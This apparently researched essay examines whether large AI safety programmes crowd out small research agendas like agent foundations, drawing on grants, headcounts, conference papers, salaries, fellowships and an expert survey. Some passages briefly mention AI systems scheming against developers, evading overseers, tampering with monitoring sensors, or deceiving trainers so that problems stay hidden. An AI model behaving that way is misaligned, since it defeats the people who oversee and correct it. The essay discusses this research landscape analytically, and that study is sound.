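A year later, Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant to date, to Resolution for theoretical research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and computing needs. The full grant is four times the size of the 2025 call. Resolution plans to pursue several lines of research at once and to pair mathematical work with experiments. It lists agent foundations among the areas that interest it, but has not promised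 to fund a team for each area.

The smaller funders' records are no easier to sort by agenda. SFF recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63.13 million across 115 in its main 2026 round, but it groups the latest grants into tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness rather than by agenda. Jaan Tallinn, its original donor, prioritises restricting AI through measures such as speed limits and off-switches, so technical research is only part of what SFF supports. Schmidt Sciences held separate calls in 2026 for interpretability and for the safety of systems with many AI agents. The awards from these calls will be easier to classify, but it had announced none by November.

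### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 of them, which is 59% of the full proposals and at most 7.5% of all applications. The £27 million available works out to an average of about £450,000 per project.

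Few of the projects that UK AISI describes resemble the large programmes at AI companies. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and information affect an AI system's behaviour, including what happens if its designers make it forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make models easier to steer towards safe behaviour. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

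OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says one reason for the gift is that today's dominant methods may stop working as AI improves. OpenAI wants outside researchers to do conceptual and "uncorrelated" work, while its own staff concentrate on research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. The gift paid for more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted, enough for about 12 at the average grant size, and did not change how UK AISI chose projects. So good proposals lacked funding, and a company with a large safety programme of its own paid for some of them.

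In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round of Alignment Project grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Alignment Project now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of the team that ran the fund have founded Resolution with researchers from a smaller non-profit, Timaeus. The Alignment Project gives no reason for its change of plan, and the two events may be unrelated. If they are related, Resolution, a large theoretical organisation, has deprived many small theoretical projects of their next chance of a grant by hiring people, without any transfer of money between them.

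### A dataset with $1 million for interpretability

Funders do not provide a breakdown of their grants by research agenda, but an independent dataset of the field's history from 2005 to mid-2026 attempts one. It records when organisations closed or changed direction, and it lists 79 grants totalling $763.6 million. It assigns $1.04 million of this total to interpretability and $96.7 million to evaluations, but neither figure is close to what the agenda received.

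The evaluations figure is too high because the dataset counts the whole budgets of government bodies that also do other work. Canada's AI safety institute accounts for $36.5 million over five years, Australia's for $19.7 million over four years, the US institute for $10 million and the EU's AI Office for $9.8 million. Together they make up 79% of the figure. The Canadian and Australian institutes also fund the Alignment Project, so the dataset may have classed some funding for alignment theory as evaluations.

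The dataset's figure for interpretability is too low. Open Philanthropy announced $737,000 for work led by Atticus Geiger in *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, and gave $562,128 to Northeastern University for David Bau's research. Together, these two grants come to $1.3 million, more than the dataset records for all interpretability research. Its average entry is nearly $10 million, so grants of this size are easy to miss. General support for an organisation that does some interpretability is usually listed under another heading. The salaries and computing power that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for their own interpretability teams are not grants.

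The dataset's totals are also incomplete. Its itemised grants from 2024 to mid-2026 come to about $335 million, less than Coefficient committed in 2025 alone. It records $24 million from SFF for 2024, but SFF's own chart shows $41 million. And it mixes money that has reached researchers with budgets that governments have only announced, such as $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a British research programme.

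These gaps matter for the dataset's most striking result, that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its funding. The expected number is each agenda's funding multiplied by the field's average number of papers per dollar. The discrepancy would disappear if interpretability had received about $40 million. One $50 million investment in the start-up Goodfire would more than account for the discrepancy, but the dataset keeps venture capital separate because investors expect a return.

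Agent foundations shows the opposite result, with more money than we would expect from its number of papers. The paper count depends on searching for particular phrases, and "agent foundations" barely appears in papers before 2024, although the subject is much older. If the dataset counts general support for MIRI as money for agent foundations, some of it may have paid for other things, since MIRI turned to policy and communications in 2024. Even with perfect data, a high ratio of money to papers would not show that an agenda has enough money, because an agenda with one salaried researcher who publishes nothing for three years would look very well funded by this measure.

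### Letting a minority of evaluators decide

When one of a funder's evaluators is enthusiastic about a small agenda and the others don't support it, whether it gets a grant depends on how the funder combines their opinions. Under regranting, a funder gives individuals a budget and lets each decide alone. Manifund publishes every regrantor's choices and reasons so that donors can judge their records. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* lists wider coverage of the field as one aim in choosing regrantors, because people in different places hear about different projects.

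SFF uses a more elaborate method called the S-process. Each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with another dollar at different levels of funding, so an applicant's first $100,000 can be rated more valuable than its fifth. An algorithm then lets the evaluators take turns giving money to whichever applicant they rate highest at that point.

Suppose ten evaluators each control $1 million of a $10 million fund. Nine think a theoretical agenda is worthless, and the tenth thinks it is the best applicant. A panel that ranked applicants by average score would probably give it nothing, but with a turn-taking method it can receive up to $1 million. One supporter can then keep an agenda producing evidence after everyone else has given up on it, whereas the doctors in Zollman's model sometimes all stopped testing the better drug.

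The drawback is that a bad project also needs only one supporter to get funded. SFF has about 40 people called Speculators, who can each approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000 in faster grants. If each had an independent 5% chance of greatly overrating a worthless project, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. The real risk is probably lower, since they don't all look at every project and can learn from one another's doubts.

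There is little evidence yet that these methods find good agendas that other funders reject. *Regranting in 2026* cites $335,000 that three regrantors gave in 2023 to Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Apollo has since grown to about forty people, but Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given it $2 million, so the usual funders had not overlooked it. One regrantor on Manifund gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure partly because Lightcone has a harder time raising money from "the usual suspects". That grant is closer to the intended use, although Lightcone runs discussion forums and an events venue and has no research agenda of its own.

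SFF, Manifund and Lightcone Commons, which uses a modified S-process, together expect to give about $117 million in 2026, only 6% of the listed total. Even at these funders, one evaluator's support may not be enough to secure a grant. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's grant rounds declined to forward some of the grants that evaluators had recommended. These funders' methods can still change what a large donor supports. Moskovitz funds both Coefficient and SFF, so some of his money can now reach agendas that Coefficient's staff would turn down.

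### Did small agendas lose money?

Theoretical alignment research gained money as total funding grew. The Alignment Project's £27 million, Tsimerman's $10 million and Resolution's $160 million all date from 2025 or 2026, and no record here suggests that theory had comparable funding before. But most of the new money belongs to one organisation, Resolution. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, has so far awarded $132,000 in its first round and another $75,000 in prizes. Together, these come to about a thousandth of Resolution's grant.

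The evidence of crowding out among individuals and very small teams is mixed. LTFF, which specialised in funding them, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. Its public database shows $1.2 million in 20 grants for 2025. This drop came as Coefficient's commitments doubled, which is the pattern crowding out would produce. However, LTFF's outgoing managers attributed its closure in August 2026 partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Their account does not suggest that donors had left for larger programmes.

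Other funders have since made small grants on a larger scale. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has given $9.15 million, almost all of it in 2026, in 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. Some of the money is for biosecurity. Many of these grants help people change careers or start a first project, so they may do little for a researcher who needs five years to work on an unpopular theory. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to Wentworth over public statements that it found contrary to its values. The withdrawal was unrelated to any large programme.

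None of these cases shows a small agenda losing money because a large programme gained it. Coefficient's budget has also been growing too fast to treat as a fixed sum. It plans to keep expanding as long as it finds work worth supporting, and in its 2025 call it offered to spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said he was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding when the staff looked for ones they had missed. If more money is available whenever a good proposal appears, cutting a large programme does not free money for a small one. This was much less true in 2023, when the field was short of money.

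It is more plausible that large programmes compete with neglected research for grantmakers' time. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its work and expects to turn down some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A recruitment post by a member of its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. In grants of $30,000, that would mean 1,000 decisions, or about four every working day. Resolution's $160 million was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. A grantmaker with too little time therefore has a reason to prefer large grants even when small ones would do more good per dollar. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch announcement for a public database of funding opportunities, describes the shortage of grantmakers as worst for small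 projects.

Resolution also expected to raise money more easily as one organisation than its founders could have done for several small ones. It acknowledged that its hiring could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who might lead new groups. It hopes to offset some of this by passing on part of its funding and recommending smaller organisations to donors. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to look for people who will found organisations around safety problems that, in its words, "no one owns".

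Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* also offers some evidence on the value claim. It estimates that the opportunities Coefficient recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some organisations and areas. By the condition for moving a dollar, a transfer would do good if more than half of the money arrived at the lower ratio, or more than a fifth at the higher. However, Coefficient was trying to attract donors when it made the estimate, and the opportunities are not necessarily neglected research agendas. Some could be large organisations that one particular donor would rather not fund.

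### What rejected applications would reveal

Lists of grants leave out unfunded proposals, but a few programmes at least publish how many applications they received. These include another UK AISI scheme, described in the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, and the AI Safety Fund, whose figures are in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

| Programme | Applications | Awards | Share funded |
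|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment Project, first round | 800 or more | 60 | at most 7.5% |
| UK AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants | over 300 | 20 | under 7% |
| AI Safety Fund, latest round | over 100 | 11 | under 11% |
| grantmaking.ai, first round | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | over 100 | 8 | under 8% |

Low success rates for grant applications do not by themselves support the crowding-out argument. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies helped to set up and which gives many of its grants for evaluations, also rejected about nine in ten applicants. Rejected applicants also did not necessarily deserve funding. The organisers of grantmaking.ai screened out 143 of their 581 applications.

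Reviewers' opinions are more informative than the rates. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 projects, but the $1 million budget covered 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing in that round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them all would have cost roughly $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. Some may since have found money elsewhere, because Lightcone Commons also considers applications from grantmaking.ai. Still, small projects can evidently pass a review and go unfunded while the field as a whole has plenty of money.

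A proper test of the rivalry claim would require funders to publish the agenda, the reviewers' scores and the reason for refusal for each rejected proposal. The reasons would show whether large grants had displaced proposals from small agendas that funders considered good enough, or whether funders had money left after funding every proposal that met that standard. The scores would show whether reviewers disagree more about theoretical work than about other proposals. If they do, regranting and the S-process have the most to offer for theoretical work.

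Following up the applicants would be even more useful. A funder's narrow rejections did little harm if most of those applicants did the work anyway with someone else's money, but may have done a lot if they left the field. Comparing them with the applicants who narrowly succeeded would give an estimate of what the next grant achieves. Even complete records of this kind would miss agendas that funders' staff have never heard of, because Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own research rather than through applications.

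## Where the researchers and the papers are

Hardly any funders sort their grants by research agenda, but staff pages and conference papers can be used to sort the field roughly. They show that agent foundations is tiny next to interpretability. There is much less evidence that this is because researchers chose interpretability instead.

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, according to one count across 70 organisations. Its compiler looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and recent research, then made an intuitive guess. For a few research agendas, the table compares this count with a separate analysis of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. One of these agendas is control, which aims to get useful work out of AI systems even if they are trying to evade their overseers.

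| Agenda | Full-time staff, 2025 | Share of staff | Conference papers, 2019 to mid-2026 | Share of papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% | 657 | 28% |
| Evaluations (for papers, only those on dangerous capabilities) | 100 | 16% | 55 | 2% |
| Control | 11 | 2% | 9 | 0.4% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% | 27 | 1% |
| Everything else | about 380 | 61% | 1,580 | 68% |

The eight people in agent foundations belong to three groups: Dovetail Research has five, CORAL two and Orthogonal one.

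### Problems with the headcount

All 40 people listed for Anthropic appear under interpretability, where they make up a third of the total of 122. But Arb Research names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including teams for control, alignment evaluations and the welfare of AI models. Google DeepMind's 30 people and OpenAI's 15 appear under general headings, although both companies also have interpretability teams, so the true figure could be above or below 122. UK AISI accounts for half of the evaluations total, but it also pays for alignment theory. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. Both rows have a general heading, so the mistake inflates the overall total but not the total for any agenda in the table.

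The omissions are probably larger than these errors. The list has only about twenty university groups, and it misses academics who work on safety without calling it that or joining a safety organisation. It also leaves out most of the people who train commercial models to behave well. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this "in some sense", mostly at AI companies. Adding 500 people to the count would nearly double it and cut interpretability's share from 20% to about 11%. Yet Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that everyone focused on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Both estimates could be right, because people who train a model to behave well usually have to make it useful too, and so may not count as focused on safety.

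Agent foundations may have somewhat more than eight people. The list puts Timaeus's eight staff under interpretability, although some of its researchers have since helped found Resolution to work on theory. It puts four people from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, under a separate theory heading. Counting both groups would bring the total to 20, about 3% of the staff on the list.

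The count can't show whether an agenda has grown or shrunk, because it lists each organisation with its current staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for instance, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. Opening and closing dates are more informative. Six of the ten interpretability organisations date from 2024, and together they employ 57 people, about seven times as many as all of agent foundations. But two of the three agent foundations groups started in 2022 and 2023, so the growth of interpretability did not stop people from starting them.

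Agent foundations lost people in 2024. On the count's assumptions, the field had 18 researchers until MIRI, which had 10 of them, stopped its technical work. A companion list of policy and advocacy organisations then includes MIRI with five people. Some of the others may have joined large programmes, but the jobs disappeared because MIRI gave up on the research.

### What the conferences accept

A language model produced the paper counts from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety; general capabilities; ethics and fairness; and truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. It also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, even though the 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS.

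Interpretability has the most papers, followed by training methods for alignment, with 457. The exact total for interpretability is a judgement call because some work on explaining models could equally be classed as explainable AI.

Counting conference papers understates the amount of some kinds of safety research. Evaluations account for 16% of the staff but only 2% of the papers. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, publishes its own risk assessments, and OpenAI puts much of its public safety work in the reports that accompany new models. Control has nine papers, although Arb Research lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and Redwood Research among those working on it. The count of 27 papers for agent foundations is probably low too, because much of that work appears in forum posts, which the analysis leaves out along with preprints, reports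 and workshop papers.

Adversarial robustness, making models resist inputs designed to fool them, was the largest safety subfield from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, although work on robustness was still growing. At least 184 of the 298 adversarial robustness papers date from 2023 or later, because the conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022.

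### Is the pool of researchers fixed?

Most of these papers have no visible tie to the organisations and funders usually associated with AI safety. The analysts searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of such bodies. For 2026, they found at least one in 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text they could retrieve (16%), compared with 5 of 9 papers for 2019. They think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure to about 17%.

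A fixed pool of safety specialists could not have produced this growth. The newcomers did not replace the established groups, whose output rose from 5 papers to 150. The earlier models that assume a fixed number of researchers therefore fit the field as a whole badly. Large, visible programmes may have helped to bring the newcomers in, although the paper counts can't show why they came. Some of them may have continued much the same research and started to describe it as safety.

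Few of them seem to have gone into agent foundations. A small theoretical agenda needs people who know the right mathematics and want to use it on that problem. The number of such people could stay almost the same while the number of safety papers grows a hundredfold.

Hiring managers similarly describe many newcomers but few specialists. One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* received 670 applications for a single post, yet interviewees also described jobs that stay unfilled for months. In late 2025 MATS, a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Organisations mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda, but MATS thought that training people to set new agendas might be more valuable.

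A shortage of supervisors can keep a small agenda small even if nobody leaves it. Suppose each senior researcher can train two newcomers. An agenda with 40 senior researchers grows to 120 people, while one with two grows to six. Both have tripled, but the gap between them has widened from 38 people to 114. The large agenda does harm the small one if it draws away somebody who would otherwise have supervised newcomers there. Losing one of the small agenda's two supervisors would halve the number of newcomers who could train there.

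### Where training programmes send people

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project with an established researcher, so the research agendas available to them depend on who is willing to mentor. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts 34 of the teams mentoring experimental work in summer 2026. Thirteen worked on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 8 on interpretability, 2 on security and 1 on something else, with one team counted in two groups. The list leaves out Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who selects fellows separately. Even so, interpretability makes up a much smaller share of these teams than of the final projects at ARENA in June 2023, which it dominated.

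Theory attracted many applicants. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 chose the theory track, and 36 of them (5.2%) received offers, compared with 6.4% of those who chose the experimental track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 36 may have ended up doing experiments. The theory track is also broader than agent foundations. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a place at ARC for people strong in mathematics who want to explain how neural networks behave, which is close to interpretability.

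MATS also has some evidence about who could do either kind of work. When it compared applicants' scores with mentors' choices, mathematical skill was the best predictor of whether an interpretability mentor would rank someone, but it predicted almost nothing about the choices of mentors who worked on dangerous capabilities. Wentworth may be right that most people in interpretability were never available to agent foundations, while the few who were available are the ones interpretability mentors pick. The evidence is thin, because those mentors ranked only 41 people.

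Most fellows seem to stay in the field after training. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports a similar figure for 647 alumni of nine fellowships. Most of those still in safety work at non-profits. Clay estimates that about 4.5% of the alumni took jobs outside the safety teams at leading AI companies. Clay's figures are rough judgements from LinkedIn profiles, made without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

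It is less clear how many joined the companies' safety teams. The categories in MATS's 2025 alumni survey overlap. Of 18 respondents from one group, 94% are listed at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. But MATS says that fellows of its Anthropic mentors often go on to long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. An established programme can therefore provide a newcomer's first project, mentor and job.

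But fellows also start new organisations, even though the programme's mentors come largely from big ones. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded safety start-ups, and MATS counts Timaeus and Simplex among these. Both appear as interpretability groups in the headcount.

Neither MATS nor Clay publishes alumni's destinations by agenda. Someone who trained in agent foundations and now works on interpretability counts as a success in both sets of figures, because they are still in AI safety. Such moves would be the most direct evidence that large agendas draw people away from small ones. MATS already knows which tracks its applicants chose and which mentors accepted them, so it could look for these moves by asking alumni what they work on now.

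### Pay

In March 2026 Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertised a salary of $350,000 to $500,000. AE Studio, a consultancy that spends some of its own money on alignment research, offered $180,000 to $240,000 for work on projects chosen partly because they lacked resources, according to a listing on Tangerine Feed. The lowest salary Anthropic advertised for its role is therefore $110,000 above AE Studio's highest, before counting any shares in the company.

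Some non-profits pay nearly as much as the companies. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* offers $286,000 to $503,000, which overlaps almost completely with Anthropic's range. Other non-profits have usually paid much less. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* collects US tax filings from AI safety organisations and related charities, in which 2023 pay clustered around $178,000. That figure is not directly comparable with the 2026 adverts, because pay has risen since then and the filings mostly cover people earning over $100,000.

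METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, and that its recruiting depends partly on fundraising because company pay has risen so steeply. A non-profit with $4 million for salaries can employ 16 people at $250,000 each but only 10 at $400,000, even if no funder reduces a grant. METR's is the clearest case of competition for staff in these records, but it involves evaluations, which is one of the larger agendas. The companies may also be raising pay to compete for capability researchers as much as for safety staff.

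The same pressure would apply to agent foundations researchers who could get those jobs. The Corrigibility Research Fund's first round totalled $132,000 across eight awards, well under half the lowest salary in Anthropic's advert. Established theorists have at least one reason to turn down such an offer, because scientists who change topic tend to do less successful work at first. New graduates have no speciality to lose, so the difference in pay probably most affects people who have not yet joined any agenda, and counts of researchers who left don't include them.

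## Expert judgments of which agendas are undervalued

Agent foundations has about eight full-time researchers, but a small agenda does not necessarily deserve more. Nobody can yet measure what an additional researcher would achieve, so most of the evidence on whether an agenda is undervalued is expert opinion. O'Brien and colleagues, several of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected such opinions in what they describe as the first survey to rank areas of technical safety research.

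### The 105-area survey

O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the broad categories they knew, then rated areas within them by scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more in funding over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Each area's score, out of 25, is its two average ratings multiplied together.

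The table shows the five highest-scoring areas and some others that matter for the crowding-out argument. The last column ranks them by importance alone.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating importance | Rank by importance alone |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 | joint 1 |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 | joint 5 |
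| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 | joint 3 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | joint 5 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 | joint 11 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 | joint 16 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 | 27 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 | joint 19 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 | joint 3 |
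| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 | 51 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 | 58 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7 | 59 |

Evaluations ranked highest, although they were already one of the field's larger agendas. O'Brien and colleagues still think evaluations of dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance. Of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Safety funding has grown several times over since early 2025, so the next $10 million may achieve less than it would have then. Research on how AI agents interact with one another is a better candidate for a neglected area that experts value. Every area in that category ranked in the top 30.

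Embedded agency ranked next to feature and circuit analysis, near the bottom of the table. Embedded agency is a central topic in agent foundations and concerns how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. Feature and circuit analysis is the core of mechanistic interpretability. The survey therefore gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's low opinion of mechanistic interpretability, but a funder who trusted these ratings would move money from both areas to evaluations and monitoring, and would have no reason to move it from interpretability to agent foundations.

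Areas received only 5.2 ratings each on average, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 of the 105 areas because two or fewer people had rated them. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth. Embedded agency had 11 raters, so its low position depends less on any one person's rating.

The survey also didn't ask respondents to compare two areas directly. Since respondents kept to categories they knew, largely different people rated embedded agency and biological evaluations. If evaluation researchers rate their own subject more generously than theorists rate theirs, the ranking partly reflects that difference. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the responses were anonymous.

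### Work that takes longer than two years

Some areas scored well on importance but badly on tractability. The survey's summary gives their number as eight, but the full results list nine. Six are security problems, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, securing the software supply chain and stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere. Two are oversight methods. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer, and iterated amplification uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. The ninth area, understanding how language models reason, is also among the 15 that O'Brien and colleagues call most promising, although it missed their cut-off for tractability.

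The definition of tractability disadvantages slow theoretical work. Suppose an agenda costs $1 million a year, will have nothing to show for eight years, and then has a 10% chance of solving a central problem. An expert could think this the best value for money in the field and still disagree that $10 million over two years would bring measurable advances, because the extra money wouldn't produce the ideas sooner. If the agenda were rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, it would score 10, less than embedded agency's 10.96.

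Ten million dollars is also a very large sum for agent foundations, which has eight researchers. Over two years, it would pay for 20 more at $250,000 a year each. An expert might doubt that the agenda could absorb 20 more people and still think that adding one would be very useful.

But this definition only partly explains theory's low ranking. Ranking by importance alone lifts eliciting latent knowledge from 39th to joint 19th and access control from 44th to joint third, but it lifts embedded agency by only one place and decision theory by two. On average, the experts who rated these last two topics leaned towards agreeing that solving them would significantly reduce the risk, but less strongly than the raters of most other areas did.

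The wording of the importance statement may partly explain the scores. Respondents could strongly agree with it both for an area that could prevent human extinction and for one that could prevent an attack killing a few hundred people, so the first wouldn't necessarily score higher. Much of the argument for agent foundations is about preventing extinction. Ideas may also score lower because they are unfamiliar, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments with grant reviewers.

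### Why people leave hard problems

Wentworth's explanation of why the field favours easy problems gives another reason to be careful with expert opinion. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two newcomers, Alice, who works on eliciting latent knowledge, and Bob, who works on debate. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob has some simple results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has produced something, but can hardly tell whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. On Wentworth's account, most people in the field end up working on easy problems in this way, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

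The survey is consistent with Wentworth's choice of examples. Respondents rated eliciting latent knowledge slightly above debate on importance and slightly below it on tractability, but there were so few raters that both differences could be due to chance.

Selection like this can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of those on hard problems leave, compared with 10% of those on easy ones. After three years, about three people remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, so 92% of those remaining work on easy problems, even though nobody has taken anyone else's job or grant.

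Closing Bob's programme would not bring Alice back, because she left for lack of progress. She might have stayed if a funder had been willing to pay her for years without results. The argument therefore doesn't support the rivalry claim. It doesn't establish the value claim either, since Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones under this model, and refers readers to other essays for the case that they aren't. But if the model is right, an agenda's popularity is poor evidence of its value. Surveys of active researchers would have a similar problem, because they mostly reach the people who stayed. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people to rate only what they knew.

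Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She sees no way to start on that problem, so she turns back to an easier one and then finds a justification, perhaps that future AI systems will solve the hard part. This explanation is difficult to test because Carol's justification might still be correct. A chief executive who wants to keep building more powerful AI also has an incentive to prefer whichever theory of safety is easiest to reconcile with doing so.

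Wentworth would recruit people with a much stronger technical background and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Like the isolated doctors in Zollman's model, they could keep testing ideas that everyone else had dropped, including bad ones.

### Theory without feedback

One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replies that much of this supposed retreat to easy problems is researchers sensibly prioritising tractable ones. The reviewer also cites OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. On that view, a large amount of weak alignment research does not show that the field has gone unusually wrong. Alice may also have given up too early, because an argument that a method fails in the worst case seldom rules out every messier version that might work in practice.

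A deeper objection is that people make mistakes in long chains of abstract reasoning unless something outside the argument corrects them. Physicists, whom Wentworth hopes to recruit, can usually compare a theory with an experiment. Where they can't, as in much of string theory, they still disagree about whether the work deserves funding. A mathematician can check a theorem about an idealised agent, but the proof doesn't show that any real AI system resembles that agent.

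The record so far favours the critics of theoretical research. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts the same for alignment. MIRI's decision to stop its own technical research also counts against theory.

However, deep learning may be a misleading precedent, because its failures are usually easy to see. Developers can spot a bad translation, but a model that deceives them may produce answers they like. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that a company that trains its model until a problem no longer appears may only have hidden it. The essay criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people rate highly, for this reason. Quick feedback could then make an empirical programme look successful while the danger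 remained.

Deep learning's history also gives some encouragement to people with unpopular ideas. Many academics once looked down on making neural networks bigger, and early work showing how predictably this improved them attracted little attention. But researchers who tried it could see the improvement almost immediately, and agent foundations lacks such quick feedback. The case for funding theory is stronger where it covers failures that today's experiments can't reveal, or where it makes predictions that researchers can test on existing models. Resolution plans to attempt the latter by pairing mathematics with experiments.

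### Many small bets

AE Studio's case for neglected research doesn't depend on any particular theory. The consultancy, which had about 150 staff when it turned to alignment and had previously put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, argues that the number of plausible approaches to alignment is vast and that researchers have properly explored only a few. The most popular agendas may be local maxima, better than anything similar but worse than something very different. Trying many neglected approaches would then cover more of the possibilities than adding people to the popular ones.

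Whether this works depends on each bet's chance of success. Ten independent bets with a 2% chance each have an 18% chance of producing at least one success. If each has a 0.2% chance, that falls to about 2%, and a single agenda with a 10% chance would be a much better choice. Each bet must also be large enough to reach any critical mass it needs.

AE Studio's first list of ten ideas was less varied than the argument requires. Five relied on neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces, including a proposal to train AI systems on people's brain signals, so they could easily fail together. Another was to develop provably safe AI architectures. The other four were ways to bring in people or money, such as lobbying governments to fund alignment research and starting safety businesses. AE Studio called the list its first best guesses and warned that many of the ideas might be ill-conceived.

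AE Studio also offered an explanation for the neglect of neuroscience. Alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science, so few of them follow research on the brain, and some confuse learning from the brain with expecting AI to resemble one. If so, these ideas have received little work because few people have considered them, which would be more encouraging than if many had tried them and failed. However, AE Studio chose them partly because its own staff had the right skills.

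One of the first ideas it worked on was self-other overlap. This means training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that it will find deception harder. By June 2026 the project was in the portfolio of the AI Alignment Foundation, a non-profit that AE Studio founded. The foundation lists three other projects:

- gradient routing, which confines chosen knowledge to one part of a neural network so that engineers can later remove it
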